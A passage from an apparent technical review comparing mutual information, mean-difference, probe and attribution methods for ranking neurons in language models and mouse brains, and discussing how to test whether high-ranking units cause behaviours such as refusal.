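To save time, Gurnee and colleagues kept only the 1,024 neurons in each layer with the largest mean difference before computing any of these rankings. That was half of each layer's 2,048 neurons in the smallest model and one in sixteen in the largest. This filter removes the neurons that mutual information is supposed to add, because it scores a neuron with a symmetric U-shaped link the same as one with no link.

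Gurnee and colleagues suggest a similar two-stage design for future work, with a fast heuristic to find relevant neurons and a slower method to refine the choice. This is sensible for linear relations, but when the relation is U-shaped, the heuristic discards the relevant neurons before the slower method can evaluate them.

Logistic regression was also the wrong test for nonlinear links. For the symmetric toy unit from earlier, predicting the behaviour at both extremes gives an F1 of 0.8. A logistic regression on the raw activation makes the same prediction for every example, so its F1 is at best 0.67. If mutual information had found such a neuron and the mean difference had picked one with a weaker, linear link, the mean difference could still have scored higher.

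U-shaped relations were unlikely in the Pythia models. Their neurons apply a function called GELU, whose output never falls below about −0.17, so they can't have strong activations of both signs, unlike the gated neurons in most current models. This rules out the most plausible kind of U-shape, in which a neuron has a different role at each end of its range, though a relation could still peak in the middle of the range.

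The labels were also simple. French text and Python code are fairly narrow categories, and a model that benefits from recognising one of them may well have a neuron that fires on it. The comparison did not include broad behaviour labels such as refusal, where U-shaped relationships are more likely.

Averaging over features could also have hidden a real advantage of mutual information. If it had raised the F1 by 0.1 for five features in a hundred, the average would have risen by only 0.005, which is about how much the scores for mutual information and the mean difference differ in the table.

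The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that, among neurons that already have a large mean difference, ranking by mutual information doesn't pick noticeably better predictors of simple input features. A researcher who wants only such predictors can skip the mutual information calculation. Most of the datasets had thousands of text sequences, so the comparison provides little evidence about small samples.

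### Separating the ranking from the probe

A probe's accuracy is a questionable measure of how well units are ranked, even when every relation is linear. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* that accuracy depends on both the quality of the ranking and how well the probe learns. Earlier studies had often ranked units with a probe and then judged the ranking by the same probe's accuracy.

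To separate the two, Antverg and Belinkov ranked the 768 coordinates of word representations in a multilingual version of the language model BERT. Their labels were grammatical attributes such as tense and gender, in nine languages and three layers, which gave 156 cases. They compared three rankings:

- by the weights of a linear probe;
- by the mean difference;
- by a Gaussian probe, which models the activations as bell curves and builds a list by repeatedly adding the unit that most improves its predictions.

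They then tested every ranking, its reverse, and a random order with both the linear and the Gaussian probe. In almost half of the cases, all the rankings beat the random order, which beat all the reversed ones, as expected. In the others, the choice of probe could matter more than the ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear probe did with its own. Sometimes the Gaussian probe failed, and the linear probe did better even with a random or reversed ranking.

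Part of the Gaussian probe's success came from memorisation. Its selectivity on control tasks was lower than the linear probe's once the sets of units were large enough.

The Gaussian ranking is the closest of the three to mutual information, because it ranks units by how well a fitted model predicts the label. If the Gaussian probe fits a separate bell curve for each label, it can also use a difference in spread between the labels, which the mean-difference ranking ignores.

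For small sets, the linear probe was more accurate with units from the Gaussian ranking than with units from its own, but for large sets its own ranking was better. The small-set result is mild evidence that an information-based ranking can pick better individual units, even when accuracy is measured with a linear probe. But the Gaussian method also takes account of the units already on its list, so its advantage may come only from avoiding duplicates. Ranking by mean difference usually gave the third-best accuracy, although it was better at picking units that the model used.

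When many units are selected, accuracy hardly distinguishes good rankings from bad ones. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, trained a linear classifier to recognise parts of speech from selected units in BERT. With 100 of a layer's 768 units, its accuracy was 0.92 for units chosen at random and 0.95 to 0.98 for units chosen by the rankings they tested. With 30 units, its accuracy was 0.81 for random units and 0.91 to 0.95 for ranked ones, a wider gap.

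Gurnee and colleagues avoided part of this problem by training the same kind of classifier for every ranking and by using at most eight neurons. But the comparison still favours linear rankings if the classifier can use only linear relations. A fairer test for single units would use a table of the behaviour's frequency in each of ten activation bins, filled in on one set of examples and tested on another.

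### Agreement between rankings

Another approach is to check whether different methods pick the same units, without using a judge. Fan and colleagues compared six methods this way in three language models related to BERT, with parts of speech, semantic categories and types of phrase as labels. The methods were the mean difference, three regularised linear probes, the Gaussian probe and a score for how often a unit's high activations coincide with the label. None of them ranked units by mutual information.

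They report that the best methods share more than 60% of their top units. The average agreement was lower. They measured overlap as the number of units on both lists divided by the number on either, and averaged this over each method's pairings with the others:

| Method | Average overlap with the other methods |
|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.269 |
| Linear probe, both penalties | 0.258 |
| Linear probe, L1 penalty | 0.240 |
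| Linear probe, L2 penalty | 0.177 |
| Coincidence of high activations | 0.156 |
| Gaussian probe | 0.086 |
| Random choice | 0.021 |

When two lists of equal length have an overlap of 0.269, about 42% of the units on each list are also on the other. This is far above chance, but a researcher who changed methods would still often have to replace more than half of a shortlist.

Fan and colleagues suggest that units found by several methods are more likely to be informative. This is reasonable for linear relations, but agreement between methods can't reveal an advantage of nonlinear ones. Four of the six methods are linear, so a ranking that correctly put units with U-shaped relations at the top would differ from most of the others and score badly. Agreement alone also can't show whether the Gaussian probe's overlap is low because it finds different real dependence, because it models the activations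 poorly, or because its greedy search goes wrong.

Antverg and Belinkov also found that, in every case, the top 100 units from all three of their rankings had more units in common than the 1.7 expected by chance. The linear probe and mean difference rankings usually agreed most.

They also checked whether rankings were stable across languages, which is a better test of whether to trust them. For grammatical number in Spanish and French, the mean-difference lists shared 70 of their top 100 units, compared with 13 expected by chance. The Gaussian lists were rarely consistent across languages. A stable ranking can still miss every U-shaped unit, but if a ranking changes completely between similar datasets, researchers can't rely on any particular unit near the top.

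### A comparison on mouse neurons

A fairer test of mutual information against correlation comes from neuroscience. Pospelov and colleagues applied their INTENSE method to the hippocampus, a brain region where many neurons respond to an animal's location. Sixteen mice explored a box containing four objects for about ten minutes on each of four days. A miniature microscope recorded a fluorescent signal that rises when a neuron fires.

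Pospelov and colleagues scored 30,105 neurons, counting each neuron once per session, against 17 behavioural variables. Four were continuous: position, speed, head direction and body direction. The other 13 were binary, such as whether the mouse was standing on its hind legs or was close to a particular object.

In the main analysis, a neuron-variable pair passed if its p-value was below 0.001 and its mutual information exceeded the average for shuffled data by more than 0.04 bits. For two variables with a joint normal distribution, 0.04 bits corresponds to a correlation of 0.23. The analysis did not correct for the number of pairs tested. About a quarter of the neurons passed for at least one variable.

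They then repeated the analysis with absolute correlation instead of mutual information, leaving out position. Both versions used the same shuffles and search for the best time delay. They judged each score by its rank among the shuffled scores instead of fitting their usual curve to those scores, which would have been stricter for correlation. At a p-value of 0.001 and without the 0.04-bit minimum, mutual information found 22,402 significant pairs and correlation found 19,040.

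That is 18% more, but most of these pairs are weak. At the false-positive rate of about 5 in 1,000 described earlier, some 2,400 of them could be due to chance. Among the stronger pairs, mutual information found 5,297 that exceeded the 0.04-bit minimum, and correlation detected only 54% of them. When Pospelov and colleagues took the same number of the strongest correlation pairs, mutual information detected 82%, so it missed far fewer pairs than correlation did.

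The difference was largest for head and body direction, where correlation detected only 30% of the strong mutual information pairs. Direction is an angle, so headings of 1° and 359° are almost the same even though the numbers are far apart. A neuron that responds most strongly to one heading can therefore have almost no linear relation to the numeric angle.

### Where the gain comes from

Mutual information was not the only difference between the two analyses. INTENSE uses the Gaussian-copula estimator, which for two continuous variables detects only rising or falling trends. To find other shapes, Pospelov and colleagues first re-express the behavioural variables. They replace speed $x$ by two numbers and an angle $\theta$ by four:

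$$x\to\big(x,\ (x-c)^2\big),\qquad \theta\to(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos2\theta,\ \sin2\theta)$$

Here $c$ is a central value of $x$, usually the median. A neuron that responds most at medium speeds responds less as $(x-c)^2$ increases, and the estimator can detect this relation.

Correlation computed on the same re-expressed variables detected 75% of the pairs with strong mutual information, up from 54%. Mutual information detected 80% of the strongest pairs found by this improved correlation. The two methods still disagreed about many pairs, but neither had a large advantage. Much of the original gain therefore came from re-expressing the variables in a suitable form, which a linear method can also benefit from.

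In a screen of a neural network, the label usually has two values and the unit's activation is continuous, so the researcher would transform the activation. A linear screen could score both the activation and its squared distance from the unit's median. Squaring worked for the symmetric toy unit, and the second score roughly doubles the computation, which is very small to begin with. The squared score would find most simple U-shapes and single peaks near the median, but it could miss a narrow peak elsewhere or a relation with several peaks. Mutual information would then be worth its extra computation only if it found relations like these.

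In simulations with known links, how well a method performs depends on the shape of the relation. Pospelov and colleagues generated 500 artificial neurons and 20 behavioural variables, and linked each neuron to one variable. For continuous variables, a neuron fired more when the variable was within a window containing 15% of its values. Most of these relations neither rose nor fell consistently, which suited INTENSE. It had the highest F1 in 47 of 54 combinations of signal strength and reliability. With strong and reliable signals, it found more than twice as many true pairs as correlation tested with the same shuffles, and 99% of the pairs it reported were real.

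For variables with two states, INTENSE performed only as well as a simple ratio of average activity in the two states. This case is the closest to screening network units against a yes-or-no label, but the artificial neurons just fired more in one state, so there was no nonlinear relation to find. The analysis of real recordings also rejects neurons that are not more active during a two-state behaviour. A neuron with the same average activity in both states, but a different spread of activity, would often be rejected even if its mutual information was high.

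Yang and colleagues' simulations, described earlier, included nonlinear links to a yes-or-no outcome, and which score worked best depended on the kind of relation. The important unknown is how often each kind occurs between real units and real behaviours.

Pospelov and colleagues also compared INTENSE with generalised linear models, a standard tool for predicting a neuron's activity from several variables at once. On artificial neurons that responded to both head direction and a discrete event, INTENSE had an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.41 for the best of the three model versions in the main comparison. In recordings from another laboratory, INTENSE found 77% of the neurons that the original researchers labelled as responding to head direction, while the generalised linear model found 29%.

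The models described head direction by 24 bins, so they could fit peaks and U-shapes too, and this result is not clear evidence against linear methods. A variable entered a model only if it improved predictions on held-out data, a demanding test for a weak signal. In the recordings from the other laboratory, INTENSE also searched for the best time delay and the model did not. The comparison shows that the choice of test can strongly affect the result even when both methods can represent the same shapes.

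INTENSE also gave different results from an established method for finding place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular location. The established method detected 60% of the place cells that INTENSE found, and INTENSE detected 40% of those the established method found. Among each method's 100 most significant cells, these shares rose to 94% and 84%. If screens of network units behave similarly, the choice of method should affect the top-ranked units much less than those near the cutoff.

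### Single units against trained classifiers

Other recent comparisons test whether single units or small sets of them can replace a trained classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on sparse autoencoder latents with ordinary probes on a model's activations, including cases with little data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. The latent-based probes did better on some of the 113 datasets, but adding them to the ordinary methods did not consistently improve results.

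The latents in this comparison were chosen by mean difference, so it couldn't reveal a benefit from mutual information. For most latents, a different score would probably change little, because a mean difference usually detects whether a latent being on or off is related to the label. The exceptions would be latents that fire often and relate to the label differently at weak and strong activations.

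Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested MLP neurons as detectors of harmful text in open-weight models. They chose neurons without labelled examples, using the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions and what the neuron contributes to the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

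Mutual information screening would have used the labels, so this result doesn't count against it. Choosing neurons by their strongest activations also favours one end of the activation range, so it could miss a neuron that is informative at both ends.

A trained classifier unsurprisingly beats single units, because it can combine many weak signals. It is normally the better choice for a researcher who only wants to detect a behaviour. Ranking units is useful for finding a few parts of the network worth studying.

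### Which comparisons could detect a nonlinear advantage

The studies differ in whether mutual information could have shown an advantage at all:

| Study | Units | Label | Scores compared | Result | Could it detect a nonlinear advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | MLP neurons in Pythia | Over 100 input features | Mutual information, mean difference, L1 regression and others | Near-tie with one neuron; L1 regression ahead with eight | Hardly, because of the filter and the linear judge |
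| Antverg and Belinkov | Coordinates of word representations | Grammatical attributes | Linear weights, mean difference, Gaussian probe | Gaussian ranking best for small sets, linear weights for large ones | Partly, but with no general mutual information score |
| Fan and colleagues | Coordinates of layer outputs | Linguistic categories | Agreement among six rankings | Mean difference agrees most with the others | No, because most of the methods are linear |
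| Pospelov and colleagues, recordings | Mouse neurons | 16 behavioural variables | Mutual information, correlation | 22,402 pairs against 19,040 | Yes, mainly for continuous variables |
| Pospelov and colleagues, simulations | Artificial neurons | Variables with known links | Mutual information, correlation or activity ratio | Clear gain for continuous variables, none for two-state ones | Yes for continuous variables, no for two-state ones |
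| Yang and colleagues | Brain measurements | Simulated yes-or-no outcomes | Binned mutual information, correlation and others | Each best for the relation that suits it | Yes, by design |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Autoencoder latents | 113 classification datasets | Latent-based and ordinary probes | No consistent gain from latents | No, because mean difference chose the latents |
| Shone and Dunlap | MLP neurons | Harmful text | Neurons chosen without labels, trained classifiers | Trained classifiers usually better | No, because no score measured dependence on the label |

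Mutual information shows its clearest gains in mouse neurons and simulations. The language-model studies in the table either excluded nonlinear links or could not have shown a benefit from finding them. A direct test would rank all the gated neurons of a current model for a behaviour such as refusal, using three scores: the mean difference, the squared distance from the median and binned mutual information. It would then measure how well each shortlisted neuron predicts the behaviour on new prompts, using a table of bins instead of a logistic regression.

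The comparison would focus on neurons that mutual information shortlists but a linear screen does not. If few of them predict the behaviour on fresh prompts, or if the squared distance also finds most of them, the two scores that take less compute are enough. If many of them do predict it, a linear screen is missing units that a researcher would want to study.

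## From a high-ranking unit to a cause of the behaviour

A unit can score highly and predict a behaviour reliably on new prompts without helping to cause it. Something else may drive both the unit and the behaviour, the unit may duplicate another unit that does cause the behaviour, or it may reflect a decision the model has already made.

### Shared causes

If a model refuses most questions about weapons, a neuron that responds to weapons will predict refusal, even if no later layer uses it to produce the refusal. Likewise, if a model makes more mistakes on long prompts, a neuron that tracks position in the text will predict mistakes.

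The choice of negative examples determines which shared causes the screen can rule out. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of searching for a neuron that responds to politicians. If the dataset contains only names of people, the search can't distinguish this neuron from one that responds to anything political. If the negative examples are random tokens, the search can't distinguish it from one that responds to any person's name. When screening for refusal, a researcher can reduce the problem by pairing each refused prompt with an answered prompt of similar topic and length.

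Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested for a shared cause directly. They ranked autoencoder latents by how much more active each was on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, and kept the top 100. Reasoning text also contains words such as "wait" and "but" unusually often, so for each latent they inserted a few of the words that activated it most into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the latents.

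A language model then wrote text that activated the remaining latents without containing reasoning, and it paraphrased reasoning text so that it no longer activated them. No latent passed every test. The ranking used standardised mean differences, but mutual information would have had the same problem, because the words and the reasoning occur together in the data. A latent that responds to "wait" could still affect how the model reasons, so these tests are stronger evidence against the label "reasoning latent" than against any causal role. In a small test, steering the latents barely changed the model's benchmark results.

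Sparse autoencoders may be especially prone to picking up such cues. Ma, Liang and colleagues model an activation as one stable cue plus variation spread over many directions. With a sparsity penalty of $\lambda$, an idealised autoencoder sets every coordinate smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. If the variation is spread over enough directions, it falls below that limit in each, and only the cue remains.

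### Redundant copies

Suppose neurons A and B always have the same activation, but later layers use only A. The two have identical scores on any dataset, so no statistic based on activations and labels can show which one affects the behaviour.

If later layers use both neurons but need only one, both are causes, yet silencing either one alone changes nothing. This may have happened when Gurnee and colleagues silenced single neurons that predicted a person's gender, occupation or whether the person was alive. The model's answers to questions about those facts hardly changed. They suggest that the model had either computed the fact before those neurons or stored it redundantly.

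Silencing a single neuron has more effect in small models. When Gurnee and colleagues silenced a neuron that responds to French, loss on French text rose by 8% in the Pythia model with about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the one with about 524,000. Shone and Dunlap found that changing many neurons is usually necessary to make a model get a fact wrong. A weak effect from silencing one neuron is therefore poor evidence that the model does not use what the neuron represents.

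### Units that register a decision

A unit that records a decision can score higher than any unit that caused it. Suppose three independent detectors are each on in half of all prompts, and a model refuses if at least two of them are on. The probability of refusal is 75% when a given detector is on and 25% when it is off, so each detector has 0.19 bits of mutual information with refusal. A later neuron that fires only when the model is going to refuse, and every time it is, has 1 bit. That neuron would rank first even if it affected only the politeness of the reply.

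A high-ranking unit is most likely to be an effect of the behaviour rather than a cause when the researcher averages activations over the tokens of the answer. Once a model has written "I'm sorry, but", any neuron that responds to apologies predicts refusal. Recording activations on the last token of the prompt excludes those neurons, but units in late layers can still reflect a result that earlier layers have already determined.

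### What a model encodes and what it uses

Antverg and Belinkov tested whether the units that best predict a grammatical attribute are also the ones a model uses. They changed the highest-ranked units in multilingual BERT's representation of a word and looked at which word the model then predicted. An intervention on tense succeeded if the model predicted the same verb in a different tense, such as "slept" instead of "sleeps", and failed if the verb changed too, such as "prepared" instead of "makes".

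Setting units to zero was ineffective. In most cases they could zero about 400 of the 768 units in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without making the model predict more words wrongly. Shifting the units towards the other value of the attribute worked much better:

$$x_j \;\to\; x_j+\alpha_j\,(\mu'_j-\mu_j)$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the unit's average for the current value, such as present tense, $\mu'_j$ is its average for the target value, and $\alpha_j$ is larger for higher-ranked units. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 units changed the gender of 37% of words without otherwise changing them. Zeroing the same 50 units did this for no words.

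The Gaussian ranking, the closest of the three to mutual information, picked the most predictive small sets of units but was usually the worst at picking units to shift. For English tense in layer 2, its success rate levelled off at 26% with 150 units, while the mean-difference ranking reached 38% with 30. This is good evidence that the information a model encodes differs from the information it uses. It is weaker evidence against nonlinear rankings, because the size of the shift depends on the difference in means. A unit with a symmetric U-shaped link would not move, however much the model relied on it.

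### Conditional mutual information

If the researcher has recorded a possible shared cause $Z$, such as topic, conditional mutual information measures what the unit reveals about the behaviour beyond what $Z$ already does:

$$I(X;Y\mid Z)=H(Y\mid Z)-H(Y\mid X,Z)$$

The researcher estimates the conditional mutual information given $Z$ by computing the ordinary mutual information separately for each value of $Z$ and averaging the results, weighted by how common each value is.

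Suppose half of all prompts concern weapons, and a model refuses 80% of those and 20% of the others. Neuron A fires on 90% of weapons prompts and 10% of others, and has no further connection to refusal. Neuron B fires on half the prompts of each kind. When it fires, the refusal rate is 95% for weapons and 35% for other topics, and when it doesn't, the rates are 65% and 5%.

| | Mutual information with refusal | The same, given topic |
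|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.17 bits | 0 bits |
| Neuron B | 0.07 bits | 0.11 bits |

An ordinary screen ranks unit A above unit B, but conditioning on topic reverses the order. Unit B's score rises because topic no longer adds unexplained variation to the refusals.

Conditioning needs more data because it divides the examples among more tables. With 2,000 examples, ten activation bins and ten topics, the plug-in bias is 0.032 bits, compared with 0.0032 bits without the topics. To have an even chance of passing a Bonferroni correction over 524,288 units, a unit needs about 0.032 bits of conditional information, compared with 0.015 bits of unconditional information. If the researcher tests only a shortlist of 100 units on 2,000 fresh examples, about 0.018 bits of conditional information is enough. Splitting each topic into five bands of prompt length would leave only about four examples per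 bin. A valid permutation test would then shuffle labels only among prompts with the same topic and length band.

The result also depends on the choice of $Z$. In the example of the three detectors, conditioning on the neuron that records the decision would reduce every detector's score to zero, although the detectors caused the refusal. Conditioning on properties of the prompt is therefore safer than conditioning on other units. But if $Z$ is the prompt's topic, a neuron that tracks topic perfectly will also score zero, whether or not the model uses it to decide.

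### How INTENSE separates correlated variables

Pospelov and colleagues faced the same problem with mice, because a neuron linked to running will also appear to be linked to speed. When a neuron passes their INTENSE screen for several variables, they compare the variables in pairs and apply the first of these steps that fits:

1. If one variable is part of another or nearly duplicates it, a fixed rule decides which to keep. For example, freezing takes precedence over resting.
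2. If the neuron is linked to both position and a zone, such as a corner, they keep the zone only if the neuron is most active there. Otherwise they keep position.
3. If the two variables are unrelated to each other, they keep both.
4. Otherwise, they compute the neuron's conditional mutual information with each variable given the other.

In the last step, if the variables carry overlapping information, the procedure divides each variable's conditional mutual information by its ordinary mutual information. It drops a variable if this ratio is below 10%, or only the weaker variable if both ratios are. If the variables carry complementary information, it keeps both unless one clearly dominates. Neuron A in the table above keeps none of its 0.17 bits about refusal once topic is known, but 67% of its 0.53 bits about topic once refusal is known, so the procedure would link it to topic alone.

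The procedure reduced the number of neurons linked to more than one variable from 1,480 to 868, mostly through the first two steps. Only 260 pairs of related variables reached the last step, which kept both variables in 92.7% of them. In this dataset, knowing how the variables were defined helped more than the information measure did.

Some false links probably remain. Pospelov and colleagues estimate that 4.5% of neurons with one true link would still appear to have several, compared with the 11.2% they observed. They don't test the conditional scores for significance, so noise could keep a weak variable above the 10% limit. The method also can't correct for anything they didn't measure.

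### Changing the unit

An intervention avoids the problem of unmeasured shared causes. The researcher runs the same prompts twice, once normally and once with the unit's activation changed, and compares how often the behaviour occurs. The prompts' topic and length are the same in both runs, so they can't explain a difference.

The researcher can ablate the unit by setting its activation to zero or its average, or steer it by raising or lowering its activation. Shone and Dunlap explain that an MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Raising the activation adds more of that vector, and lowering it far enough adds the opposite vector. They also found that neurons can steer models about as well as trained methods do when they are chosen for what they respond to and what they contribute.

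A change in behaviour is convincing only if it is specific, because large interventions damage a model's behaviour in general. When Antverg and Belinkov zeroed 600 to 700 of the 768 units, the model mostly predicted nonsensical punctuation. In contrast, silencing the French neuron left text in other languages nearly unaffected. A sensible control is to make equally large changes to randomly chosen units in the same layer.

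### Steering a U-shaped unit

Suppose the U-shaped toy unit from earlier really does cause the behaviour, whose probability is 0.8 when the unit is at −1 or 1 and 0.2 when it is at 0. Suppose also that the probability stays at 0.8 beyond the extremes. Interventions would then have these results:

| Intervention | Rate of the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Set to 0 | 20% |
| Set to 1 | 80% |
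| Set to −1 | 80% |
| Add 1 | 65% |
| Subtract 1 | 65% |

Adding 1 moves half of the examples from the middle to an extreme and a quarter from an extreme to the middle, so the opposite effects partly cancel. Subtracting 1 has the same overall result, so a researcher who found that raising the unit's value increased refusals could not reduce refusals by lowering it.

Small shifts reveal even less. If the probability of the behaviour is $a+bx^2$, adding a constant $c$ to every activation changes the average rate by

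$$b\,(2c\bar{x}+c^2)$$

If a unit's average activation $\bar{x}$ is zero, only $bc^2$ remains. With $b=0.6$, which fits the toy unit, a shift of 0.1 in either direction raises the rate by just 0.6 percentage points.

To suppress the behaviour, the researcher has to move the unit's activation towards the middle from both sides. If the U-shape is centred on zero, multiplying the activation by a factor below 1 does this, so the scaling that Gao and colleagues used on their hallucination neurons would suit such a unit. To produce the behaviour, the researcher has to push the activation to an extreme, which multiplication can't do if the activation starts at zero.

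Both extremes of the unit's activation need testing because both can be associated with the behaviour without both causing it. For example, high activations might make the model refuse, while low ones merely occur on medical questions that it refuses for another reason. Setting the unit to 1 would then raise the refusal rate, but setting it to −1 would not. Mean-difference, correlation and mutual information scores can't show which extremes are causal.

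Testing both directions is practical even for a whole model. *Neuron Persona Library*, an undated website, reports pushing each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down, and asking the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. The pushes were very strong. They started at 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream vector and were weakened only if the reply was incoherent. They therefore show how a neuron's vector can affect the model, which may differ from the neuron's effect at its usual activations.

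### Ranking units by estimated effect

Attribution methods skip the association and rank units by an estimate of their effect. The researcher chooses a number $m$ that measures the behaviour, such as how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is" as the next word. The estimated effect of a unit is its change in activation from a baseline $v'$ to its actual value $v$, multiplied by the slope of $m$ with respect to the unit:

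$$(v-v')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

One backward pass through the model gives the slopes for all units at once. A single slope can be inaccurate if the effect is curved, so the integrated gradients method averages the slopes at several points between $v'$ and $v$. RelP uses one slope but treats some of the model's nonlinear operations as fixed when computing it.

Arora and colleagues applied RelP and integrated gradients to subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used 300 pairs of sentence beginnings that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. To test a set of units, they replaced the activations of all other units with their averages and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. With RelP, about 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly on new sentences. Replacing the activations of only those neurons removed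 nearly all of the preference. Integrated gradients needed more neurons for the same result, although it used ten backward passes instead of one.

Attribution assigns zero effect to a neuron that shares a cause with the behaviour or records the decision but doesn't influence $m$, because the slope of $m$ with respect to that neuron's activation is zero. It can also find U-shaped units. For example, if $m=x^2$ and the baseline is zero, the estimated effect is positive at both extremes. But if the unit is at 1 on one sentence and the baseline is its value of −1 on the partner sentence, integrated gradients gives zero, because $m$ is the same at both values.

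Mutual information remains useful when the behaviour has no convenient $m$. For example, whether a long answer contains a mistake is not easy to differentiate, unlike a preference between two words. A researcher could screen units for such a behaviour with mutual information and then intervene on the shortlisted ones. For refusal, which the first few words of the reply often determine, attribution is probably the better starting point for finding causes.

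### Joint effects

Redundancy can cause both attribution and ablation to miss units that contribute to a behaviour. Suppose a behaviour occurs if at least one of two units is on, and both are on. Ablating either unit alone has no effect, so both appear irrelevant, but ablating them together stops the behaviour. A fairer measure averages each unit's effect over both states of the other. Turning one unit on raises the probability of the behaviour from 0 to 1 if the other is off and changes nothing if the other is on, so the average effect is 0.5. The sum of these average effects explains only two thirds of the variation across the four combinations, and the interaction between the units accounts for the rest.

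In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured how much such interactions matter in language models. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents, removed different subsets of them and recorded a score for the language model's behaviour. They fitted one predictive model that added up the effects of single latents and another that also included pairs, then used both to predict the scores for new subsets.

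Single effects usually predicted the scores well. Across 18 combinations of model and behaviour, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.978 with single effects and 0.996 with pairs. But each single effect is an average over many subsets, so it can reveal redundancy that ablating one latent at a time would miss.

Single effects worked much less well for steering. Ma, Mei and Sala added combinations of 16 published steering directions to Llama 3.1 8B and measured its responses to 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. The rank correlation was 0.587 with single effects and rose to 0.779 with pairs. For new combinations, single effects left 64% of the variation unexplained, and pairs left 39%. A researcher who steers several shortlisted units together should therefore test the combination instead of adding their separate effects.

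Testing random subsets of a shortlist is practical only if the shortlist is small. With 16 units, a model that includes all pairs has 137 coefficients, and Ma, Mei and Sala fitted it to 256 subsets per prompt. With 100 units, the model would have 5,051 coefficients, and fitting it would require thousands of subsets.
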